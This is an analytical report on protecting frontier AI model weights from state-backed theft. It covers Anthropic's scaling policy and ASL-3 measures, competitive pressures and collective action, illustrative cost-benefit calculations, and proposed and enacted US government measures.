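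Thiergart and colleagues note that the method works only if the model is much larger than the answers that must leave the enclave. A 50-gigabyte model would get out in the same 11 hours as the researcher's data. The limit also does little against distillation, which trains another model on the answers the connection is meant to carry. At 10 megabits per second, more than 100 gigabytes of text can leave in a day. Brundage doubts that a developer can do much about distillation without making its product less useful.

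A network limit also doesn't stop anyone from carrying out a disk. The draft requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted disks, so the company needs separate rules about who handles them. An attacker who has taken over the system might not need to copy the model if they can use it or tamper with it where it is.

### When weight security displaces other work

Security teams have limited time, and a demanding target for one asset can draw them away from other work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says the push to meet ASL-3 led Anthropic to neglect "unsexy" improvements. He is glad the company built up its security team, but he is no longer sure that model weights are the best thing to prioritise. He takes some responsibility for having emphasised them, and says he now better understands how hard it is to protect them from the strongest attackers.

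Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 should stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. Karnofsky considers that unrealistic in the time they had. Others were aiming for a lower standard that didn't cover such employees, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets even without limits on outbound data. If he is right, those limits, which were among the measures that took the most effort, weren't strictly necessary for what Anthropic had promised and are mainly useful as an early step towards keeping out stronger attackers.

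Karnofsky wants companies to get as much risk reduction as they can per unit of "business pain". When any strict commitment requires a lot of work for a modest gain in safety, he expects staff to do what it literally requires and neglect its purpose. He also worries that the work will fall on the employees who care most about safety and keep them from more important things.

A break-in at OpenAI shows why the neglected work matters. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm with nothing like the resources of a state, had got into the company's systems. The case shows that a frontier developer can still fail to stop a very small group, though it doesn't show that OpenAI had spent too much effort on protecting its weights.

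This is a good argument about what a company should do first, but a weaker one for leaving state attackers out of scope. Many of the routine improvements, such as removing old accounts and fixing known flaws quickly, also protect the weights, because state attackers use easy routes when they find them. The two kinds of work compete mainly for skilled people, and a company with more money can hire more of them until it runs out of qualified candidates.

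### What ASL-3 reveals about the next step

Anthropic's experience is the best public evidence that a fast-moving developer can tighten its security without halting its work. It put ASL-3 measures in place, including two-person approval and limits on outbound data, at what it called "reasonable costs", and they did not cripple the company.

This can be projected only so far, because Anthropic judged the costs for itself and gave no figures, and ASL-3 doesn't cover the attackers who are most expensive to stop. Companies also tend to adopt the cheapest measures first, and RAND's requirements rise sharply between SL3 and SL4, so the next step is likely to cost more than the last.

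Anthropic already has outbound limits, an approval system and a larger security team, and lowering an existing limit is easier than introducing the first one. Its experience is therefore a fair guide to the parts of SL4 that extend what it already does, but a poor one to isolated networks, which would change how people work much more than ASL-3 did.

Anthropic could replace some of this guesswork by publishing how much productivity it lost in its prototype secure environments. An attacker would learn very little from a rough figure, such as how much longer a typical experiment took. OpenAI and Google could run the same trial, and the SL5 Task Force could compare the results.

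Security might also become less expensive and slow research less as companies gain practice. Brundage gives the example of single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for all their work systems. It made companies more secure and saved their staff time. He doesn't expect all the expense and delay to disappear this way, but he thinks nobody will know how far they can be reduced until companies run more trials and share what they find.

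## Would a developer that secured itself alone fall behind?

A developer that tightens its security loses research time while its competitors keep working. Anthropic now gives this as its main reason for not promising state-level protection on its own. It argues that a company that stopped to build such protection would fall behind less careful ones, and that the world might be no safer. The strength of this argument depends largely on who would suffer most from a theft.

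### What a careful company stands to lose

Suppose two developers have equally good models. One stops training for a year to rebuild its data centres and research network to withstand state attackers, while the other carries on. By the end of the year, the second company has the better model, most of the new customers and its first choice of researchers. A foreign intelligence service that wants the best available model will target the second company, which is also less well guarded. The first company has fallen behind without preventing the service from getting a frontier model.

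A developer that fell behind would also find safety research harder. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky notes that some of the main risks may not appear until AI systems are highly advanced, so researchers can't study them on weaker models. A company without a frontier model would have to rely on whatever access its competitors allowed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for the others. If so, a company that slipped back a few months would lose only some of its influence.

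Karnofsky doubts that a company could warn the world by pausing, because it may be in a "grey zone" where it can't show that its model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous either. Anthropic was in this position when it adopted its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused on such evidence would look "deluded and over-alarmist", while its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks people take a call to stop more seriously when it comes from a company that might otherwise win.

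Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but give their own views, are more hopeful about the signal. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they say they think a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the risks seriously and might have pushed others to act. No frontier developer has tested either prediction with a long pause.

Karnofsky also complains that the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's judgment. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to pause or slow down, at great expense. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, relays the reply that if a company can't trust itself to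 measure capabilities accurately when the answer might force it to pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither acts selfishly than if both do. Two developers are in this situation if each would like to race ahead while the other pauses, but both would prefer a joint pause to a race. They could then both gain by agreeing to pause, but a company that says it won't pause alone may make agreement harder.

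Karnofsky strongly denies that this describes the industry. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would see another company's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". He chose not to name them.

This doesn't quite establish his point, because in a prisoner's dilemma each player also gains when the other holds back. He also needs to show that these companies would rather race than have everyone pause. That is plausible for a company in second place that thinks it can catch up, since a joint pause might keep it there. The distinction matters in practice because two companies in a prisoner's dilemma could each promise to adopt expensive security if the other did, while a company that prefers the race would refuse. Probably only a law could make that company comply.

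Recent events give some reason to doubt that Anthropic's closest competitors are all like this. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that OpenAI's leaders wrote a few hours later that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model. OpenAI had probably made its decision before it saw Amodei's essay, so neither delay necessarily caused the other. But OpenAI evidently didn't treat the moment purely as a chance to get ahead. Karnofsky had acknowledged in February that companies' attitudes could change.

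### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy has always let it relax its safeguards because of what others do, but the conditions have become much broader. According to Williams and Freund, the original 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version allowed it if any developer passed or neared a threshold without equivalent protection.

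Before version 3.0, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if its competitors were careless. Now it starts from more modest safeguards and strengthens them if its competitors are careful or it has a clear lead. Both policies could lead to the same level of security, but a company that did nothing new would comply only with the new one.

The next table applies the clauses in version 3.0 to state-level security, for a model capable enough to transform AI research.

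| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Likely effect on security against states |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone | Roughly SL4 before it continues |
| All competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety | Match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary | SL4 if they have it, unless other safeguards make up for weaker security |
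| One competitor has a much better measure that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Anthropic tries to adopt that measure |
| A close competitor has weaker protection | No specific promise | Anthropic follows its own plan, which doesn't include SL4 |

Mowshowitz points out that the policy's list leaves out the last situation, which he considers the most likely. He assumes that Anthropic would go ahead if it thought its safeguards were sufficiently better than the competitor's.

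Anthropic may not know when a clause applies. Developers keep their security arrangements secret, for good reason, and Karnofsky says it is very hard to know what protections competitors have. He sees these clauses as a way to signal intentions and doesn't expect them to solve the coordination problem. He would rather Anthropic not promise to pause whenever it lacks evidence about a competitor, because this could commit the company to a major sacrifice that nobody thinks is a good idea.

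Outside inspectors could provide some of that evidence. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, whatever other companies did. He also asked governments to require this of the other frontier developers. If evaluators worked inside every developer, they could confirm whether a competitor had reached SL4 without publishing how it had done so. Anthropic would then find it harder to say that it couldn't tell whether its conditions held.

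If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with those of competitors and list what it did to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report. This resembles what METR suggested in 2023, when Karnofsky was helping it develop the idea of such policies. Under METR's proposal, a company could carry on if its competitors were reckless, but had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

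### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a company and the public can reach different conclusions about the same security measure.

Suppose state-level security would delay a developer by three months and cut the chance of a theft from 40% to 15%. A theft would erase nine months of the developer's lead. The 25-point reduction in risk therefore saves an expected 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 months. That is less than the three-month delay, so the developer decides against the added security.

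A theft can also harm people outside the company, for example by helping a foreign government break into other countries' networks. If this harm is as bad as losing another six months of lead, the total harm from a theft equals 15 months of lost lead. The expected saving rises to 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 months, and society would be better off if the company accepted the delay.

The harm to others is the assumption that separates the two answers. If it were worth less than three months, society would agree with the company. The company would change its own mind if any one of these things were true:

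- The delay was shorter than 2.25 months.
- A theft would cost the company more than 12 months of its lead.
- Security cut the chance of theft to below about 7%.

So far, the example has no competitors in it. Now add a second developer with an equally good model and the same 40% chance of losing it, and suppose that stealing either model does the full 15 months of damage. If the two thefts are independent, the results are as follows:

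| Who adopts the security | Chance that at least one model is stolen | Expected damage | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | 9.6 months | None |
| One company | 49% | 7.35 months | 2.25 months |
| Both companies | 28% | 4.2 months | 5.4 months |

One company acting alone now saves only 2.25 months, even when we count everyone's losses, because the thief can go to the other company. If the delay still sets society back three months, acting alone isn't worthwhile. When both companies act, they save 5.4 months, and because they delay at the same time, their joint lead over the thief shrinks by only three months. The collective action argument is most convincing here, since the measure is worthwhile for the industry but not for one company alone.

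But the result depends on assuming that society loses the full three months when only one company slows down. The other developer is still working, so the country's lead over foreign competitors may hardly shrink. If society loses less than 2.25 months from one company's delay, it would still benefit from that company acting alone. The company would still lose its place to a competitor, which is a good reason for it to want a rule that binds both.

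### Whose lead would a theft destroy?

A critic could object that neglecting security doesn't protect a company's lead, since a single theft might erase it. A developer that is nine months ahead of a foreign competitor and spends three of them on security is still six months ahead. If it skips the security and its best model is stolen, the competitor catches up, at least for a while.

Amodei seems to accept part of this. He argues in his November essay that the United States can regulate AI at home without letting China catch up if it also has strict export controls and strong security for model weights and algorithmic secrets (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). On this view, security helps the country stay ahead.

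A leading American developer has one lead over its American rivals and another over Chinese developers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A three-month delay could therefore eliminate Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. If a Chinese intelligence service stole Claude, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would not shrink. Anthropic would lose some of its lead over Chinese developers, but so would every other American company.

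Stolen weights also become outdated, as RAND pointed out, so the thief's gain shrinks when the developer releases its next model. The gain lasts longer if the thief uses the stolen model to speed up research, or keeps its access and steals the next model too.

This makes the objection stronger as an argument about the national interest than about a company's own. Most of the damage from losing the lead over China would fall on people other than the developer's shareholders, like the six months of harm to others in the example. A company that thinks mainly about its domestic competitors will therefore tend to spend too little on stopping foreign spies. Anthropic says it also weighs the public's interest, so it has less excuse for ignoring those losses.

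### Declining to build, or to release

A developer that can't protect a model can choose not to train it, or can train it and give very few people access. Karnofsky mentions very limited release as an alternative to pausing. With fewer customers, a company needs copies of the model in fewer data centres and can set a much lower limit on outgoing data. But a state attacker can still steal the weights from the research network before anyone outside the company has used the model.

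If the developer never trains the model, nobody can steal it. The usual reply is that another company will train a similar one, which on Amodei's figures would probably take a few months. Declining to build would therefore only delay the risk of theft, and the other company would then have the most attractive target. Anthropic has said that no frontier developer can yet stop the most capable state attackers, so the new target might be no safer. The delay would be more useful if someone used it to improve security or pass a law.

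Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe otherwise. Karnofsky agrees that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances and has written a private document about what they might be. He doesn't want to commit to pausing, because he has very little confidence that he could specify those circumstances well in advance.

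Some people thought Anthropic had already made this commitment. A commenter under Karnofsky's post says Anthropic employees told them at various events that the company was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't. The commenter had always thought this goal was unachievable and expected Anthropic to change the requirement before having to meet it. In the post, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the old policy, but he accepts that the policy easily gave the impression of a binding promise to pause and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

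Williams and Freund say Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Mowshowitz is more worried about what the company loses by dropping the promise. He argues that a developer has to prepare to be able to pause, and that without a firm commitment Anthropic may not be ready if it ever decides it should.

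Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of a developer choosing not to build. Amodei says the company delayed pretraining from November to January mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, because it wanted a higher standard of both. No incident prompted the delay. He calls it "very substantial" in such a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and six weeks is 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months. He could extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

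Anthropic has therefore shown that it can slow down for security before any law requires it to. In February, Karnofsky had written that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. He may still be right, since no clause in the policy forced this delay and six weeks is far less than the years he thought state-level protection might take. Even so, the dispute is now about how long a company can delay without falling too far behind and how much security it would gain, rather than whether it can slow down at all.

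In the invented example, a six-week delay would be worth it for the company if it cut the chance of theft by a little over 15 percentage points. Six weeks is enough time to remove old copies of the weights or tighten access to them, but not to build a shielded data centre. Deutscher reports that Anthropic is replacing some of the outside software it uses with its own code to make its weights harder to steal, which gives attackers fewer suppliers to go through.

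### Calling a measure necessary without adopting it

Anthropic describes its recommendations for the industry as what is needed to keep catastrophic risks low. Mowshowitz concludes that anything less is "by construction, insufficient". He would expect Anthropic to meet at least its own recommendations, especially while it is ahead. He also repeats the view of Peter Wildeford, another commentator, that not doing so would be a sign that voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

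Anthropic can answer that it recommends SL4 only for models above certain levels of capability, so the policy doesn't imply that ASL-3 is too weak for every model. It can dispute little of the criticism for models above those levels. The policy commits Anthropic to admitting when its models pose a significant risk, even if competitors' models pose a similar one. Karnofsky also agrees that companies can't keep risks low without regulation. He and Mowshowitz mainly disagree about whether a company in this position should go ahead anyway.

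The collective action argument also fits some safeguards better than others. Holding back a dangerous feature achieves little if every competitor sells the same one, but a developer that protects its model's weights keeps thieves from getting that model whatever its competitors do. In the example with two developers, one acting alone still achieved about two-fifths of the reduction in risk that both achieved together. It would achieve more if its model were clearly the best, because the thief couldn't get an equally good one elsewhere.

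Anthropic could also make smaller promises that don't depend on anyone else. Williams and Freund suggest, for example, that it commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. If it made that commitment for its research into extreme security, outsiders could check that the work continued when it became inconvenient, and Anthropic wouldn't have to promise a result it might be unable to deliver.

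### What Anthropic has asked the law to require

If the obstacle is that no company can act alone, a law that binds all of them would remove it. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, and conclude that Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation. In early 2026 they thought its efforts fell short, though they acknowledged that the political climate was difficult. Amodei came close to agreeing in an essay that June. He wrote that the measures Anthropic and others had campaigned for, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". He thought the evidence of AI's power and risks had since become undeniable, in large part because of Mythos.

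Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), also from June, proposes a law for the largest developers. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework says that model weights are a target for "sophisticated state actors", and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a shorter summary, mentions "well-resourced state actors". Each developer would have to maintain a security programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise", test its defences regularly, and report any theft of weights to a government agency within 15 days of discovering it.

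The framework doesn't require developers to reach SL4 or any other specific level of security. A strict regulator could decide that the theft of a very capable model would be catastrophic, so its developer must be able to stop states from stealing it, but the developer could equally argue that the consequences would be modest and that its existing programme was enough. The agency could seek civil penalties from developers that fail to run the required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. The framework doesn't list weak security among these failures, although a finding that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe could lead to fines or restrictions.

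Amodei's November proposals are tougher. Deutscher reports that Amodei wants auditors to simulate cyberattacks to test how well developers protect their weights. He also wants the government to block models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". According to Stanton, the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. This matters because a state can steal a model that its developer never releases.

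| | Recommendation to the industry, February 2026 | Proposed law, June 2026 | Proposed law, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attackers | Users backed by "top-tier states" | A threat to model weights | Strong security as part of staying ahead of China |
| Required security | Roughly SL4 for the most capable models | A programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise" | Better security as models become more capable |
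| Who checks | Ideally an outside body | The developer, which reports to an agency | Government or licensed auditors |
| If security is too weak | No penalty | No specific penalty | The government can block the model |

Anthropic has moved towards what Williams and Freund asked for, and Amodei now says openly that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But Anthropic's June proposal was for a law that would require less than the company considers necessary, and neither Stanton nor Deutscher reports a specific security level in the November proposal. There are good reasons to leave the level out, since a fixed list of controls could soon become outdated and Congress might be more willing to pass a flexible rule. However, a flexible rule solves the collective action problem only if a regulator interprets it strictly and consistently for every developer.

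In Karnofsky's experience, it is much easier to get regulators to require something that developers already do than something nobody does, because policymakers care a lot about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down. If every developer waits for a law before it builds SL4, legislators will have no working example and may believe the companies that call it impractical. A developer that ran even part of its research at SL4, and published how much time it lost, would make such a law easier to pass.

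## What can only governments do, and what have they done?

Stopping spies partly depends on powers that companies don't have, which is why many people think of it as a job for governments. A law could make every developer spend more on security, for example, but it couldn't give any of them a source inside a foreign intelligence service. Companies can do some of the tasks involved as well as any government can, but they can hardly do others at all.

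### The case for government help

The Cipher Brief argued in 2025 that developers could not deal with foreign governments alone because they lacked the state's "unique tools, authorities, and resources". It noted that the US government already had programmes to counter economic espionage and protect defence contractors, and called for something similar for AI.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) wrote in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, that asking commercial companies to defend themselves against a determined state is "a recipe for failure." He thinks the leading developers resemble private nuclear facilities more than ordinary technology firms.

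RAND's claim that developers would probably need government help is narrower, because it covers only SL5. Nevo also makes an economic argument in the proposal for IFP. A foreign government might plant a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in a future war, and the flaw wouldn't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime. This explains why a company might do too little, but it doesn't show that the company can't do more. It supports regulation or public money at least as well as it supports leaving the job to the state.

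### Seven tasks

| Task | What a company can do | What takes a government |
|---|---|---|
| Learning who plans to attack, and how | Study attacks on its own systems, buy commercial research, compare notes with competitors | Intercept foreign communications and run agents abroad |
| Background checks | Verify identity and work history, interview candidates | Search police, immigration and intelligence files |
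| Counter-espionage | Watch its own premises and systems, dismiss staff | Follow suspects, tap phones, make arrests |
| Retaliation and deterrence | Ban accounts, sue, publish its findings | Impose sanctions, restrict exports, attack foreign networks |
| Realistic test attacks | Hire former intelligence hackers | Use a spy agency's current tools and methods |
| Checking foreign hardware | Choose suppliers, test samples, combine parts from different makers | Draw on secret intelligence about tampering, ban a supplier nationally |
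| Armed protection | Hire guards and build barriers | Fight off a military raid |

Advance warning may be the most useful measure on the list. A developer that learned a foreign intelligence service was trying to recruit one of its cooling contractors would know which of RAND's 38 attack routes to check first. The Cipher Brief proposed classified briefings, modelled on a programme that already provides them to operators of critical infrastructure. Company staff need security clearances to attend such briefings, so IFP also proposes that the government clear key staff faster.

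Companies hold part of this information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a system through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats. Its director told Congress in June 2026 that this sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allows companies to tell each other (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). Only a government can give that guidance, and it would cost very little.

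Employers can catch many fake applicants without government records. Nextgov, a news site about government technology, reported in December 2026 that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs at the company. A skilled engineer with a real degree and career and a secret arrangement with an intelligence service is much harder to catch. Government files might reveal the arrangement, but they may contain little about someone who has lived mostly abroad.

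A case at OpenAI shows how counter-espionage can be divided between a company and the government. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), on 30 September OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October. OpenAI says it used its own models to study the device and work out who had planted it, and has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026).

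Prosecutors have not charged the engineer with foreign espionage, and the government has not said whether he was acting for a state, according to a Washington Post report that appears in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). OpenAI found the device and identified a suspect, and the FBI had the power to arrest him. That division of work would have been much the same even if he was acting for a state. Tucker also reports that the room had no security camera when the device was installed. OpenAI could have put one there without the government's help.

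Arnold points out that arrests come after the spy is already inside. They may also not lead to a lasting conviction. One former Google engineer received a prison sentence for stealing AI trade secrets, but a court partly overturned his conviction in August 2026, according to reports collected in Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026).

Deterrence is even less certain. Only a government can retaliate in kind, because a company that hacked a foreign intelligence service in revenge would probably be committing a crime. But sanctions threaten a company like Alibaba more than an intelligence service, because the company has foreign customers to lose. They are therefore a more promising response to distillation than to the theft of weights.

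IFP proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command test developers' defences by attacking strategically important AI systems every quarter. They would use zero-days, physical break-ins and the credentials of a simulated rogue employee, and the company would have to fix critical problems quickly. Commercial testers can't reproduce much of this. However, an agency may hold back its best zero-days to avoid exposing them. The agency would also learn exactly how to get into the developer's systems, which would concern anyone worried about what their own government might do with the weights.

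Hardware is difficult for both developers and governments to secure. Arnold cites a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, which warned that Chinese components could give China hidden access to American data centres and that buyers often had no alternative. A developer can't solve this by spending more if nobody else makes the part, and American officials can't simply inspect a Chinese factory. But a government can find the weak points and pay for other sources. Under IFP's proposal, the Commerce Department would trace AI hardware from the factory to the data centre, including shipping routes. The proposal also suggests lists of trusted suppliers and reserves of critical parts.

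Companies need the state least often for physical protection. They can hire armed guards, and they need soldiers only against something like a raid by foreign special forces. The Gladstone report also described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. The data centre's owner can presumably do more than an army to prevent attacks that cheap.

### The work that stays with the company

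Whatever a government does, a developer still chooses who can open the weights, how its networks connect, whom it hires and how much it spends. Meserole says that many of the important controls for frontier AI, such as access controls, test attacks and continuous monitoring, are "foundational to all cybersecurity". The developers' own industry body therefore regards much of the work as familiar. Meserole was talking about AI security in general, though, so his remark doesn't show that ordinary controls would stop a top intelligence service.

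These choices can matter more than the help. Suppose 500 employees could each copy a model's weights acting alone, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being willing to do it for a foreign government. These numbers and the effects of the two measures in the table are invented.

| Measure | Chance that at least one person with access is willing |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Government vetting removes half of the willing | 22% |
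| The company cuts access to 50 people | 5% |
| Both | 2.5% |

Vetting would have to remove nine out of ten of the employees willing to help an intelligence service to do as much as the cut in access. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the company's measure, because the service would concentrate its recruiting on the 50 people who still had access. That makes vetting those 50 more valuable, and there are far fewer people to vet.

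Government help often depends on what the company has already done. If the FBI warns a developer that an employee is working for a foreign intelligence service, the developer needs records of what that employee has opened and copied. If it never kept them, it may have to assume that everything the employee could access was stolen.

### Three plans for working together

The published proposals differ mainly in how much they would require of companies. The Cipher Brief proposed mostly voluntary measures. The president would declare AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector and put one agency in charge of helping it. Agencies would publish detailed guidelines for securing unreleased models, and developers would set up a centre to exchange warnings.

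IFP proposes a national "sprint" of two to three years, led from the White House, to develop everything needed for SL5. Several tasks would go to agencies with unusual expertise. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would work on replacing insecure code without changing what the software does. The government would also license or release some of its technology for making hardware tamper-resistant, which it has so far been reluctant to share.

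The aim is to have the tools ready before anyone has to use them. The government could later require developers to adopt them, pay them to do so, or let them decide. This avoids an early argument about slowing research but postpones the hardest decision. Developers could still reject excellent government-built tools as too inconvenient.

Arnold would make that decision in advance. He wants to leave low-risk models unregulated and put the most dangerous ones under near-military rules, with government-audited data centres, federal clearances for staff, and legal protection of the models as state secrets. In return, the government would share the cost, which he describes as a strategic co-investment.

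All three would give companies more work. Even in Arnold's plan, which gives the government the largest role, private developers would run the laboratories and train the models. None of the three suggests that a developer should wait for the government before improving its defences.

### What the US government has done

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), makes one recommendation directly about protecting developers. It is for the defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies and CAISI (the government's AI testing centre) to work with leading developers so that the private sector can "actively protect AI innovations" from hackers and insiders. Under this wording, companies protect their innovations with help from the agencies.

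The plan also calls for technical standards for data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". These data centres are for military and intelligence use, so a commercial research network would benefit only if its owner adopted the standards. The plan also recommends keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of the infrastructure that supports AI development and setting up a national centre for sharing information about AI security threats. Cybersecurity Dive doubted at the time that agencies that had just lost many staff could carry out such an ambitious plan, and noted that CAISI in particular was struggling.

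On 23 April 2026, the White House issued a memorandum on distillation. It committed the government to telling American AI companies which groups were copying their models and how, helping the companies coordinate, and developing best practices with them (Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation*). The Next Web reported a fourth commitment, to explore ways of holding the perpetrators accountable.

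Lawfare welcomed the speed of the response but found the specific actions "underwhelming", and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* called for concrete accountability mechanisms. A committee of the House of Representatives had advanced a tougher bill the day before the memorandum. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would create a public list of those responsible for copying American models and authorise sanctions against them.

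In June, the government made its broadest offer. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure their most advanced technology. The partnerships may include the following:

- sharing intelligence about threats
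- joint test attacks
- help with vetting staff
- security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone"
- better physical and digital security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

This closely matches what the proposals had asked for, but it only lists what agencies may offer, and the work depends on Congress funding it.

The joint advisory of 8 September gave developers a public attribution of the distillation campaigns backed by three agencies, which no company could have produced alone.

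Three months later, on 8 December, the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" developers' "models, research, and people", and that it was collaborating with the laboratories to defend against them (Lotz (2026), *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The NSA did not explain what this collaboration involves, though it may include some of the partnerships that were due by about October. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* is suited to this work, but its web page gives its mission as securing AI in national security systems and the defence industry. A developer's research network doesn't clearly fall into either category, even if the developer also sells to the Pentagon.

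Set against the seven tasks, the American measures look like this:

| Task | Most relevant step | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | April memorandum, NSPM-11, NSA statement | Promised for distillation in April and offered more widely in June; the NSA says it is collaborating |
| Background checks | NSPM-11 | Offered to willing companies |
| Counter-espionage | FBI arrest at OpenAI | In use, at least after a company reports a suspect |
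| Deterrence | September advisory | The government has named companies; the House bill would add sanctions |
| Test attacks | NSPM-11 | Offered as joint exercises, without the quarterly schedule IFP's proposal wanted |
| Foreign hardware | AI Action Plan | A general aim of excluding adversaries' technology |
| Armed protection | NSPM-11 | Physical security of data centres, with no mention of armed forces |

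The government has therefore addressed most of the tasks on paper, but its public action has focused more on distillation than on the theft of weights. Its secret help against break-ins may be further along than the public record shows, since neither the NSA nor a developer would want to describe it. In one joint exercise that became public, Anthropic instead helped the government, working with American intelligence agencies to have Mythos look for flaws in the government's classified systems.

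Britain's documented role is smaller. Its AI Security Institute measures how well frontier models can hack, and Meserole reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved one of the institute's complex simulated networks. Such tests help a developer judge how much a thief would gain from stealing a model, but they don't prevent the theft. Britain also joined the five-country warning about new models in June 2026. It has its own reasons to do more, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

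### What government help costs a developer

Government protection usually comes with secrecy. The president ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, and the public can't tell from the NSA's statement which developers are getting help or whether it works. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a published list of defences would help attackers. But secrecy also makes a company's promises harder to check. A developer could say that its arrangements with the NSA were excellent but classified, and outsiders couldn't verify the claim. Arnold has written a book about the failures of American open-government laws and still thinks the most dangerous models should be state secrets, which suggests that he considers the danger serious.

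A second worry is influence, because the NSA would be helping to protect models that it also wants to use. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that "we want access to all the models" (Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026)). A June executive order also created a voluntary programme that gives the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before developers release them more widely, and the NSA's director decides which models are advanced enough to qualify.

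Reuters reported in December that the NSA was considering requiring government clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, and requiring that it see significant code-breaking discoveries first (The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026)). The NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology". *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow this research.

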